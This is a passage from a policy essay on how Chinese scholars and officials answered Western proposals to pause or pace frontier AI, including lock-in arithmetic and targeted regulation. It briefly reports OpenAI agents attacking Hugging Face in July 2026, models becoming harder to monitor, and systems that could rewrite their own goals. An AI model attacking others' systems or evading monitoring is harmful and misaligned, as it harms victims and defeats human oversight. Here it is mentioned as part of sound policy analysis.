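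By October 2025, Chinese laboratories also had more to lose from a fixed threshold. The one proposed in 2023, GPT-4's level, would have stopped American companies first, but DeepSeek and other Chinese companies had since passed that level and would have been stopped too. A ban on superintelligence would not have restricted anything they were doing when the call was signed.

The statement also left room for the uses of AI that the Chinese government promotes. FLI presented it as an alternative to slowing AI in general, and Hardin's release called for controllable tools in health, energy and education. Russell went further, saying it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. But Max Tegmark, FLI's president, said in the same release that experts "want to ban it". Signatories could accept either interpretation, and Russell's comes close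 to China's official formula of coordinating development and safety, which Zeng used in his interview.

Finally, signatories had little reason to expect immediate consequences. According to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, the 2023 letter caused much debate but did not change the industry's pace.

The wording made the call easy to sign, but that cannot be the whole explanation. It seems to help explain Zhang Peng's signature, since a chief executive could back the ban without changing any product. A company behind the American leaders might even gain if everyone agreed not to build superintelligence. But the same reasoning applies to DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, where FLI found no signatories. Most prominent Chinese academics could also have signed as easily as Yao, and there is no sign that they did. Those who signed must also have had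 reasons that their colleagues lacked or felt less strongly.

### Was the call foreign to Chinese debate?

Writing in Asia Times, Jan Krikke, a former Japan correspondent, described the signatories as mostly Western and traced their alarm to a European tradition of fearing one's own inventions, from *Frankenstein* to the Manhattan Project. Chinese thought, in his account, treats intelligence as part of nature and technology as an extension of human order, so Chinese planners trust the state to steer AI and put it to use. He wrote that Western thinkers argue over whether artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people) should exist, while Chinese policymakers want to know how AI can serve social stability.

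Krikke's essay is weak evidence of Chinese opinion. He compares Western thinkers with Chinese policymakers, and comparing American policymakers with Chinese scientists might have given the opposite result. The one Chinese thinker he quotes, the Confucian philosopher Tu Weiming, is writing about humanity's place in the cosmos, not superintelligence. He does not mention Yao or Zhang Ya-Qin, whose signatures are an obvious problem for his argument.

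Superintelligence wasn't a new subject in China. Huang Tiejun, who signed the 2023 letter, published an article in 2015 about a "superbrain" that could improve itself, according to Logogram. He was hopeful, but wrote that nobody yet knew whether people would meet "angels or devils". In 2021 he and six colleagues wrote a paper on defending against the risks of artificial general intelligence. More recently, Fudan University researchers included a section on "Risk Characteristics in the Age of Superintelligence" in a report on AI ethics, which had advisers from philosophy, law and other fields.

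Direct Chinese criticism of the statement is hard to find. Two issues of *AI Safety in China*, which follows Chinese experts closely, covered the period from the statement's launch to early December 2025, and neither mentioned it. Perhaps few Chinese experts wrote about it, or the editors thought other news was more important. The best evidence of disagreement is what Chinese institutions and scholars were writing about the same danger at the time.

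The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, published a 58-page report on AI safety a month after the launch. CAICT ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It rated loss of control over human-level AI medium-low because, although the harm would be very severe, it was unlikely soon and the technology was immature. It rated data leaks from chatbots in certain industries higher, at medium.

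With that method, a technology that nobody has built will almost always score low. FLI argues that governments must act *before* superintelligence exists, since they may not be able to afterwards. The statement was easy to sign because nobody had built superintelligence, but that also made the danger look less urgent to CAICT, which did recommend long-term monitoring and technical preparation. One contributor to DigiChina's *Forum*, a 2026 collection of expert comments on Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference, drew a similar contrast between Chinese discussion and Western debates that "emphasize existential risks from superintelligence".

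A ban on *development* might also seem strange in China for legal reasons. In a *Science* article summarised by Concordia AI, Chinese legal scholars and industry experts explained that the country's rules mostly govern companies that offer AI services, and exempt scientific research and the release of open models. FLI's ban would apply to development, which Chinese regulators had mostly left alone.

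Zhou Hui, a law scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who co-wrote the article, proposed in a separate essay that the State Council, China's cabinet, should have the legal power to suspend the development or use of specific high-risk AI systems. The power would be subject to strict criteria to prevent abuse. He cited warnings by leading scientists that a superintelligence with the wrong goals could threaten human survival. He shares the signatories' worry, but he would let developers continue until the government had grounds to stop them, while FLI would forbid the work until developers had earned permission. His proposal applied only to China, so it needed no agreement with Washington.

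Specialists in international relations and security also took the danger seriously. Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading national security think tank, warned that autumn of losing control over advanced, self-learning systems. She also warned that uncertainty about technology could lead the great powers to misjudge each other, and strongly criticised the United States for treating China's rise as a "tech war". According to Concordia AI's summary, which does not mention a ban, she ended by calling for a balance between security and development. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua had argued in April 2025 that China and the United States needed to rebuild trust to address AI's existential risks.

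### What Xue Lan said on Capitol Hill

At the end of April 2026, Xue and Zeng spoke alongside Tegmark at a public meeting in Washington on the existential risks of AI and international cooperation. Senator Bernie Sanders convened and chaired the meeting, and David Krueger of the University of Montreal was the fourth speaker. *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), from Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, dates the meeting to 30 April. MIRI cites a video of the live broadcast dated 29 April, and the time difference with Beijing may explain the discrepancy.

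According to the institute's summary, all four speakers thought that AI could plausibly become uncontrollable if nobody dealt with the risk, and that current assessments might underestimate it. They compared the cooperation they wanted to nuclear arms control during the Cold War. Their agreement on these points is not surprising, since Sanders had presumably invited people who were worried. Xue runs the institute, and it did not publish a text signed by the speakers, so the summary is only a rough guide to what he would endorse in his own name.

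Xue himself proposed cooperation while development continues. He suggested "safe zones" where American and Chinese researchers would work together on safety technology, recognise each other's standards, agree on ways for systems to work together and jointly monitor risks. He described Chinese regulation as learning by doing, with government and companies cooperating, and wanted both countries to help poorer ones catch up in AI. He also complained, in a remark that MIRI quotes, that existing regional and bilateral agreements were "fragmented and not as effective as they should be".

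Neither the institute nor MIRI reports that Xue endorsed a pause, prohibition or other halt. He said the real competition was over who could develop "the most capable and safest AI systems". Someone who wanted to stop at a certain level of capability would probably not have described the competition that way.

Zeng came closer to FLI's position. He told the panel that nobody had scientific evidence that superintelligence could be kept safe enough to rule out catastrophe, or "a practical way" to do it. If that is true, FLI's first condition for lifting a ban has not been met, but neither account quotes him concluding that a ban should be in force. Sanders did reach that conclusion, and in September 2026 he introduced a Senate bill to prohibit superintelligence.

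## Would a pause preserve the US lead, as many Chinese experts suspect?

A pause would preserve the American lead only if it held Chinese laboratories back at least as much as American ones, and the Western proposals differ greatly on this. The 2023 letter would probably have helped Chinese companies catch up. Amodei's September 2026 plan came with measures he expected to widen the lead, and the clearest Chinese statements of the suspicion that a pause would preserve it came in the days after he published the plan.

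### The argument step by step

The lock-in argument is the claim that a pause would fix the current ranking of countries and so preserve the US lead. It runs as follows:

1. The country in front proposes that everyone stop or slow down.
2. Everyone complies, so the ranking stays as it was on the day of the agreement.
3. The leader's government and companies write the rules on what counts as safe, who may train large models and when work can resume.
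4. Controls on chip exports keep the follower from making up the ground, both during the stop and after it.

Only freezing the ranking requires a pause. The United States has restricted chip sales to China for years without one, and a leader can also write rules during a race. The argument is therefore much stronger against a pause combined with export controls than against a pause alone.

It is unclear which Chinese scholar first argued that a pause would lock in the US lead. The academics who discussed FLI's letter in spring 2023 did not make this argument, as far as their published remarks show, but by September 2026 it was a standard reply in the state-run English-language press. The words "lock in" also appear on the American side. Anthropic wrote in *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, that the US and its allies might be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" by closing loopholes in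 chip controls and acting against distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The paper did not propose a pause, but Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown four months later, and a Chinese reader who knew the paper could easily connect the two.

### What Amodei asked for in September 2026

In an essay published on 12 September, Amodei called for outside evaluators and slower progress at AI companies, and set out what Washington should do about China. According to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, he wanted the US government to keep advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment out of Chinese hands, and to act against smuggling and the remote use of data centres abroad. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* adds that he wanted to prevent "unauthorized distillation by companies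 in authoritarian countries" and urged democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible". He also wanted better protection against the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

Journalists disagreed about how strictly Amodei tied the slowdown to the US lead. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* took this to mean that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the US and its allies. The Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao's *中国回应AI“放缓论”倡多边主义 学者指中美AI合作需剥离战略竞争* ("China answers AI 'slowdown' calls by advocating multilateralism") made *widening* the lead a precondition for slowing. The Indian Express' reading would let American companies slow down until China had almost caught up, while Lianhe Zaobao's would let them slow only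 if China slowed more.

One sentence of the essay supports part of the stronger reading. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a People's Daily Online reprint of a *Global Times* report, quotes Amodei's belief that his measures, done well, would "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years, which he called the window when AI matters most geopolitically. The sentence shows that he wanted and expected a wider lead, but not that he would refuse to slow down without one.

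He also wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", as KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports. In the same essay, he warned that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the world. The day after publishing it, he told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down.

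His position on the lead had not softened by his second essay, at the end of November. In it he wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

### How Chinese experts replied

Ma Jihua, whom the *Global Times* describes as a telecom industry expert, made the lock-in argument most directly. He told Qi that leaders who find it harder to stay in front "want everyone else to slow down". He thought American companies had become nervous as Chinese models improved quickly, and had called for a slowdown to put pressure on China.

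Ma added that no company would slow down, since "they all want others to slow down while they keep running". This weakens the lock-in argument more than he seems to have noticed. If nobody slows down, no agreement preserves the US lead, and only American pressure on China remains, which existed before Amodei's essay. His complaint therefore makes more sense as a warning about a one-sided slowdown than about a pause that everyone observes.

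Li Yong, a senior research fellow at the China Association of International Trade, thought that American technology companies and politicians both saw AI as the key to continued US global dominance. He called the slowdown a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming advantage. Zhou Mi, a trade researcher at the Chinese Academy of International Trade and Economic Cooperation, said that Americans always assume "other countries will do to them what they would do to others", and that this thinking splits the global supply chain. Neither explained how a slowdown would affect the gap between US and Chinese models.

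Xiang Ligang, a veteran observer of telecom and technology policy, saw an inconsistency in Amodei's position. He told the *Global Times* that Amodei accepts that pacing would eventually need China's cooperation, but also wants limits on chips, computing power and models so that the US can pull further ahead. The two aims can coexist, since rival states have often negotiated limits on weapons while trying to outdo each other. But Amodei did not explain what China would gain from joining, which most governments in its position would ask.

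The two researchers in that report focused on commercial interests. Xiao Qian, speaking as vice dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, said Chinese open-source models were challenging Anthropic on cost, performance and popularity with developers worldwide. She thought Amodei wanted to restrict Chinese companies' access to American technology to protect his company's competitive advantage. Liu Shaoshan, who once worked with Amodei, directs research on embodied AI (AI in robots and other machines) at the Shenzhen Institute of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics for Society. He argued that when people believe AI will decide the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure", which raises its valuation and the barriers its competitors face. He still thought long-term risks deserved serious attention.

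Anthropic has commercial reasons to want weaker Chinese rivals, but a proposal could narrow or widen the gap whatever the motive behind it. Suspicion of Anthropic's motives is also not limited to China. People's Daily Online reported that the American investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to concentrate economic and technological power in Anthropic.

Hu Xijin, a former editor-in-chief of the *Global Times*, was more balanced than the paper, whose editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook". According to *美大佬喊「AI煞車」 環時:新冷戰劇本 為遏制中國發展* ("US bosses call for AI brakes") in World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper in the United States, Hu thought that Amodei's proposal reflected both a real rise in the risk from AI and Amodei's continued hostility towards China. He said American companies were worried about safety, computing power and energy, while Chinese models were catching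 up, cost less and were widely used, so people would inevitably see a slowdown as both controlling risk and suppressing competitors.

Sun Chenghao, an associate research fellow at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, told Lianhe Zaobao that Amodei's measures could have legitimate grounds in security and intellectual property. But he said they could easily turn into competition policy if they were ultimately judged by whether they delayed China's AI progress. He said the two sides agreed on the need for safety but disagreed over how it should relate to development and who should define the rules.

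Sun's test separates proposals that the *Global Times* commentators treated as one. Protecting weights from theft passes easily, because it would also stop criminals from running a stolen model with its safeguards removed. Placing independent evaluators inside American companies has no direct effect on China. Rules against distillation are harder to judge because they could protect a company's property or stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, but they also slow a competitor. A ban on selling advanced chips is the hardest to defend as a general safety measure, because it mainly limits how much computing power Chinese companies have, whatever they use it for. Amodei's prediction that the measures together would widen the American lead gives Sun's concern a good deal of support.

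Zhu Feida, an associate dean at Singapore Management University's School of Computing and Information Systems, told the same newspaper that Americans agreed on staying ahead of China but disagreed about how. He said China did care about model safety but objected when outsiders treated its AI development as a threat.

These are not the views of Chinese academia as a whole. Ma and Xiang come from telecom commentary, Li and Zhou from trade research, and a state newspaper chose to quote all four. The Paper, a Shanghai outlet, reported on the same events in *三巨头齐踩刹车，AI扩张会减速吗* (2026) ("Three giants hit the brakes; will AI's expansion slow?"), and none of the Chinese experts in that article complained that a slowdown would preserve the US lead. Hu Yanping, a distinguished professor at Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, thought parts of the talk of AI doom exaggerated the crisis, but warned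 that present safety methods were nearly useless in an open environment. The think-tank head Tian Feng was concerned that AI agents act in milliseconds while human safety teams take minutes or hours to respond. He also expected higher compliance costs to make it harder for new companies to enter the industry.

### What a stop would do to a 12-month gap

Simple arithmetic shows when the lock-in argument holds. Suppose the leader is 12 months ahead, meaning that the follower would need 12 months at its normal speed to reach the leader's present level. Suppose also that both normally move at the same speed. Then:

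new gap = old gap + leader's progress − follower's progress

The figures below are an illustration and not a forecast. They measure progress in months of work at normal speed.

| Design | Leader's progress | Follower's progress | Gap at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month ban on training anything above the leader's present level | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Six-month freeze of everyone where they stand | 0 | 0 | 12 |
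| 24 months with both at half speed | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 24 months with the leader at half speed and the follower at quarter speed | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| 24 months with the leader at half speed and the follower at full speed | 12 | 24 | 0 |

A six-month ban on training AI systems beyond the leader's current level would halve a 12-month lead, because the follower could keep advancing until it reached the limit. A 12-month ban would let the follower catch up. The 2023 letter resembled this design, since it called for a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The argument that a pause would lock in the US lead therefore does not fit the proposal that started the debate.

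FLI's 2025 call to ban superintelligence would have had a similar effect, since the leading companies would probably reach that limit first and the others could keep going in the meantime. This may help explain why a Chinese scientist could sign the statement and still distrust Amodei's plan, although no signatory has given this reason.

A freeze that applies to everyone preserves the current ranking. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues comes fairly close to such a freeze, though they expect the US to lose its lead under it, presumably because having more chips would no longer be much of an advantage. A freeze also lets whoever has the best existing models keep using them, so a temporary commercial advantage could last for years.

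Slowing both countries equally would extend the leader's advantage in time. If the follower is 12 months of work behind, it would need 24 months to do that work at half speed. The leader would therefore have each new military or commercial system for twice as long before the follower matched it.

The lead grows when the follower slows more than the leader, as in the 18-month example. This is the case in which Chinese experts are right to speak of a lock-in. Amodei's plan would widen the lead in this way if its chip and distillation measures against China work as he predicted. Slower American progress on its own would narrow the lead.

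The table leaves out what happens after a pause. FLI did not ask companies to stop buying chips or developing better training methods, so an American company could have saved up six months of improvements and used them all in its next model, reopening part of the gap. A follower could do the same, but the company with more chips and money would probably gain more. So even the pause design that most favours the follower might not help it for long.

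### How large the lead is, and what sustains it

The real gap was much smaller than 12 months by autumn 2026. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind the American ones across dozens of tests. A six-month ban on going beyond the leading model's level would have reduced that gap to about two weeks if Chinese companies had kept up their speed. A Chinese government that wanted only to catch up would therefore have had good reason to accept a pause like the one the 2023 letter called for.

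Other measures also show the gap closing. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, in which the difference between the top American and Chinese models fell from more than 1,300 points in May 2023 to 39 points, or 2.7%, in March 2026. These figures imply that the leading model scored about 1,450 in 2026. If the scale was similar in 2023, the earlier gap was almost the whole score, so the Chinese model must have been extremely weak, or there may have been no real competitor yet. The fall is therefore a poor guide to how fast Chinese models caught up. The small gap in 2026 is consistent with other evidence, though it doesn't convert directly into a lead in months.

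These figures make Ma's suspicion about timing reasonable, because American leaders became more interested in slowing down as their lead shrank. Amodei gives another explanation. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers, and he compares studying them then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He changed his mind after AI began speeding up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. These events happened in the same months as the Chinese advances, so the timing cannot show whether they or the Chinese advances changed his mind.

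The arithmetic also assumes that the follower's speed does not depend on the leader's. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, questions this in *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* Chinese companies save effort by distilling American models, copying methods that have already worked and using published research. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not do this.

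If Chinese companies learn partly from American models, delaying those models would also slow the Chinese companies. For example, if distillation and similar methods put them about six months ahead of where they would otherwise be, and American laboratories hold each new model back for an extra six months, the Chinese companies lose roughly six months of fresh models to learn from. ChinaTalk concludes that such delays would probably sustain the true gap and might widen it. It expects limits on computing power, or on the use of AI to automate research, to shrink the US lead but not eliminate it.

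The US lead also rests on computing power. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) estimates that the US has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, while 80,000 Hours puts the ratio at roughly 16. Either would be a big advantage. Parrack argues that more chips allow a country to run more AI researchers and more experiments at once, so the advantage matters more as AI takes over research work. He concludes that pacing might slow the US only slightly overall, or not at all.

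ChinaTalk and Parrack wrote to reassure Americans that the US could slow down without losing its lead. For readers in Beijing, the same analysis is evidence for the lock-in argument, since it suggests China might stay behind even if only the US slowed down. But the estimates depend on export controls continuing to work, and Parrack discusses what would happen if the controls failed or if China pooled its chips. The controls already have gaps. NDTV reported that Chinese companies rent advanced American chips remotely in Southeast Asia, and that President Donald Trump was open to selling China Nvidia's H200 chip, which Beijing had avoided buying to develop its own industry.

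### Why Amodei wants a lead, and why US officials oppose slowing down

Amodei's company, Anthropic, had explained its reasons in May. It said that the Chinese Communist Party could use powerful AI for military power and for surveillance and repression, which have always needed human enforcers. It also claimed that a lead makes caution easier, because in a close race companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It added that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the US has a large advantage.

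The company also pointed to weak safety practices in China. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results by the previous year. A US government centre found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests that used a common jailbreaking method, compared with 8% for American reference models. These figures are a good reason to want better safeguards in Chinese models, but they don't show that keeping China behind is the safest response. China might adopt stricter rules if it had more influence over them, and a close race could make both sides careless, whichever was ahead.

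The disagreement is mostly about what a lead is for. Anthropic sees it as extra time that American companies can use to work on safety. But if the US can use that time and still stay ahead, China cannot catch up. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, published on the American legal site Lawfare, that China will not agree to a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place. He thinks the US should be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. That threat would probably confirm the suspicion of Chinese experts, even if it produced an agreement.

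American officials opposed a slowdown because they expected it to weaken the US lead, not preserve it as Ma feared. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the US could not have a moratorium without losing its competitive edge to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted companies held accountable for what they built but thought it important to stay ahead. Trump called the campaign for a slowdown a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the US. He also said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had put the American lead at six to nine months and argued that "every month counts".

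Trump and Ma reached opposite conclusions because they had different measures in mind. Trump worried that American companies would slow down while Chinese companies continued, which in the table removes the US lead within 24 months. Ma worried that the US would hold China back while its own companies carried on. Qi's article treats the two American camps as partners in containing China. Both want the US to stay ahead, but they disagree about whether a slowdown would help, so the officials' opposition is some evidence that Washington did not design the proposal to keep its lead. Stan similarly argued that the Chinese commerce ministry had answered a chief executive's personal blog post as if it were White House policy.

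Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, a US group that forecasts AI development, thinks that making superintelligence safe would need many years of slower progress, far more than the US lead would cover, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He wants the US to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China", and then negotiate. This would answer the lock-in argument, because the US would give up some of its lead before asking China for anything. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would have the US resume development as slowly as it could without losing, and try to slow China down as well.

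## Why do some who accept the danger still oppose a general slowdown?

Some Chinese experts oppose a general slowdown because they think the danger lies in particular AI systems, so governments should restrict those systems and let the rest of the field move at its own speed. Unlike the lock-in argument, which is about who would gain from a slowdown, this objection would stand even if the two countries were level and both kept their word. Gao Wen and Gong Ke made this case at a forum at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, which the *South China Morning Post* covered on 3 December 2026. Both accept that AI can be dangerous, as does Xue Lan, who moderated their session.

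### The essays they were answering

The forum followed two essays that American chief executives published on 30 November. Amodei wrote his for American lawmakers. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, explains that AI legislation had largely stalled in Washington and might revive once Democrats took control of Congress in January. Amodei wants a law that requires risk assessments, testing, audits and outside evaluators inside companies. It would also set "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement".

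The speed limit is Amodei's most specific proposal. The Greek business newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reported in *Anthropic* (2026) that a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a frontier model to make later models more capable, and that regulators could extend the wait. Amodei compared the limit to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away. The Romanian broadcaster Digi24, in *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate*, described a narrower rule, under which models could not improve their own abilities autonomously during that time. Most laboratories already use AI to write code for new models, and only the wider rule would interrupt that work. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, supports the wider reading by reporting that Anthropic itself will wait 14 days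 before using a new frontier model to improve future ones.

Anthropic had also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. According to Digi24, the company had delayed the internal use of another advanced model and moved some developers to safety work.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, propose limiting how far superintelligence may exceed people and raising that limit as confidence in safety grows. They also want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new threshold of capability. They suggest measuring capability with perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. The main test for the first threshold would be whether people can still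 monitor what the model is doing. They add that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". In a post reprinted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the limit "a high-level idea" and said the details would matter a lot.

Altman and Brockman think it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", and Amodei rejects stopping outright. The forum's panellists were therefore arguing with people who shared much of their enthusiasm for AI, and the two sides disagree less than reports of a Chinese rejection suggest.

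### The case for restricting systems instead of speed

Gao said that regulators should concentrate on making AI trustworthy and not curb progress over any single worry, according to the Free Press Journal. Any restrictions should target systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong wanted evidence and market forces, not powerful people with vested interests, to set the pace. He described AI as an engineering system built by people, not an uncontrollable force of nature. His model was civil aviation, where strict safety rules exist alongside constant innovation, and he urged mandatory incident reporting. *Китайские эксперты отвергли призывы Запада* ("Chinese experts rejected the West's calls"), in the Russian newspaper *Vzglyad* (2026), gives much the same account, but it also relies on the *South China Morning Post*, so it does not independently confirm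 the remarks.

Neither man set out his reasoning step by step. Put together, their remarks suggest this argument:

1. AI will bring large benefits in many fields, and a general slowdown would delay all of them.
2. The serious risks come from particular systems and behaviours.
3. Regulators can restrict those systems before they do irreparable harm.
4. Governments should therefore restrict those systems and leave the overall speed to evidence and demand.

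The American executives agree about the benefits. Amodei writes that he entered the field because he thought AI would be the best way to speed up medical research. If he was right, a slowdown would also cause deaths, among patients who would have lived had a treatment arrived a year or two earlier. The argument also appeals to people with no stake in the rivalry with America. In the 2023 survey by Zeng Yi's centres, most of those who opposed a pause still wanted mandatory frameworks. The two sides disagree about whether regulators can identify the dangerous systems in time.

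The dangers they have in mind also differ from the loss of control that worries Amodei and Altman. In July 2026 Gong told *Global Times* reporters Lin and Chen that embodied AI "carries far graver risks" than the flawed text of earlier models, because a machine can make dangerous mistakes in the physical world. He called responsible oversight of increasingly capable tools the biggest current challenge. A faulty robot is a serious hazard, but engineers know how to investigate one and correct the design.

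Xue is closer to them. He advises the Chinese government, and ChinaTalk lists him as a participant in a 2024 dialogue in Beijing that drafted a statement on red lines, meaning capabilities or behaviours that no AI system should be allowed to have. Gao makes an exception for systems that rewrite their own goals, and so concedes that such systems might exist. He usually stresses the opportunity, as in *Seizing the Historic Opportunity for the Development of Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier essay in a *People's Daily* series on Xi Jinping's thought. The translator notes that Gao's laboratory is a partner of the Chinese technology company Huawei and is on the US entity list, which restricts American exports to the organisations it names. Gao therefore has an institutional reason to distrust American proposals, just as Amodei has commercial reasons to make them.

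### Can regulators spot a dangerous system in time?

The strongest challenge to Gao's position is Xue's warning that companies building the leading models may not know in advance when a model will cross its limits. A regulator who depends on the developer's tests probably won't know either. A rule against systems that go beyond their design would then apply only after a system had done so. It would presumably have covered the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but only after the attack.

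Altman and Brockman report that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. If so, a rule that depends on noticing bad behaviour becomes less reliable as the systems become more dangerous. Chinese rules also exempt research, so a system might rewrite its goals inside a laboratory long before those rules applied to it. China has no comprehensive AI law, although Beijing confirmed in May 2026 that it was speeding up work on one.

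Other Chinese experts doubt that developers can fix problems as they appear. Dong Yinpeng, chief scientist of the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, told the Global Times in November that researchers usually look for weaknesses after developers finish a system. He called this "increasingly inadequate" because new risks may emerge as models become more capable, even after researchers have dealt with the old ones. He Jifeng, a computer scientist and member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, wanted developers to build in trustworthiness throughout research and development, partly through formal methods, which check mathematically that a system does what its designers specified.

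Neither man called for a slowdown, and Dong's company sells safety work. But Dong's diagnosis is a reason to care about the speed of development as well as particular systems. If a team needs three months to test a model and a new model arrives every two months, the team will have tested four of six models after a year. A second team would clear the backlog, unless testers must understand one model before they know what to look for in the next.

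Gao could answer Xue by proposing that regulators set the limit well below the point of danger, test models repeatedly during training, or require developers to prove that a larger model is safe before they build it. All of these would slow developers down. A safety margin wide enough to cover what developers can't predict would also hold back many harmless systems, which is Gao's objection to a slowdown.

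Regulators would also have to keep up with the technology. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI could go from an amusing toy to what he calls a country of geniuses in a datacentre. Chinese regulators drafted their 2023 rules for generative AI much faster, but those rules covered problems they could already observe, such as unreliable data and unlabelled content. Writing a test for a system that might change its goals is harder, because there is no agreed way to identify a model's goals.

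### What aviation supports

Gong is right that aviation has improved under strict rules, but regulators must approve a new aircraft design before it carries passengers, and the manufacturer must show that it is safe. If governments treated AI the same way, companies could not release a frontier model, or perhaps even train one, until they had shown it was safe. Altman and Brockman's thresholds are closer to this system than Gao's rule, which starts from a faulty system.

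Aviation regulators also ground whole fleets. In March 2019, after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes had killed 346 people, China's regulator was among the first to ground the aircraft, and Chinese airlines did not fly passengers in it again until early 2023. Other aircraft kept flying, so the example supports Gao's preference for restricting only the faulty system. But it also shows that a stop of nearly four years can be an ordinary part of safety regulation.

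AI would be harder to ground than aircraft. Airlines know where their planes are, but many Chinese companies publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and no regulator can recall every copy. A regulator that wanted an equivalent of grounding would have to act before release, which again means making developers wait. Aviation safety also depends on learning from crashes that are limited in scale, as road safety does in Liang Zheng's comparison with cars. Incident reporting would teach AI regulators in the same way if the first serious failures were small. Gong did not explain what they should do if the first failure was very large.

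Gong's trust in market forces fits the comparison less well. Passengers avoid an airline with a record of crashes, so the airline has a direct reason to be safe. When an AI system breaks into someone else's computers, the victims may never have been customers of the company that built it. Gong has good reason to be wary of powerful people with vested interests, and Anthropic had listed its shares on Nasdaq in November, shortly before the forum. But companies that profit from moving fast have vested interests too, and a market gives them great influence over the pace.

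### How close Gao comes to a limit on recursive self-improvement

According to economist Noah Smith's newsletter Noahpinion, the biggest question in the American debate about pacing is whether to curb the use of AI to design better AI. Gao's exception comes close to this question, because a system that builds its own successor could give it different goals, and the original designers would have trouble saying what its "original limits" were.

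| Proposal | What triggers the limit | What the limit stops | What regulators need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao | A system could exceed its design or rewrite its own goals | That system | Which systems could do this |
| Amodei's speed limit | A company has a new frontier model | Use of the model to improve later ones, for 60 to 90 days | When the model was ready and how the company uses it |
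| Altman and Brockman | A model reaches a threshold of capability | Further progress, until the developer demonstrates safeguards | How capable the model is, and whether the safeguards work |

Amodei's rule avoids the problem Xue raised because it doesn't require anyone to recognise a dangerous model. Unlike Gao's, it would apply to a perfectly obedient model that wrote excellent code for its successor. Regulators would still need to see inside companies to know how staff were using a model, so the rule has its own verification problem.

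The wait would also slow some AI development much more than the rest. Suppose each model depends on the previous one and work stops during a 90-day wait. The wait would add about an eighth to a 24-month development cycle, but if AI shortened the cycle to one month, the wait would extend it to four. Companies would keep working with their older models, so these figures exaggerate the delay, but a fixed wait still matters most when AI is speeding up its own development. Someone who wants to restrict only the dangerous part of AI could therefore support the wait without contradicting themselves. Neither newspaper reports what Gao thought of the 60 to 90 days.

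This panel's members reportedly agreed that the industry is already dealing with recursive self-improvement, and much of their discussion was about it. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* claims that the Chinese "don’t really believe in recursive self-improvement or superintelligence", or they would worry more about being a year or two behind. That may describe some planners in Beijing, but it seems a poor explanation for the panel's opposition to a slowdown. A person can accept that AI helps to build AI and still doubt that the process will run out of control, and Gong's confidence in engineering suggests something like that view.

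### Su and Jia's case against the nuclear model

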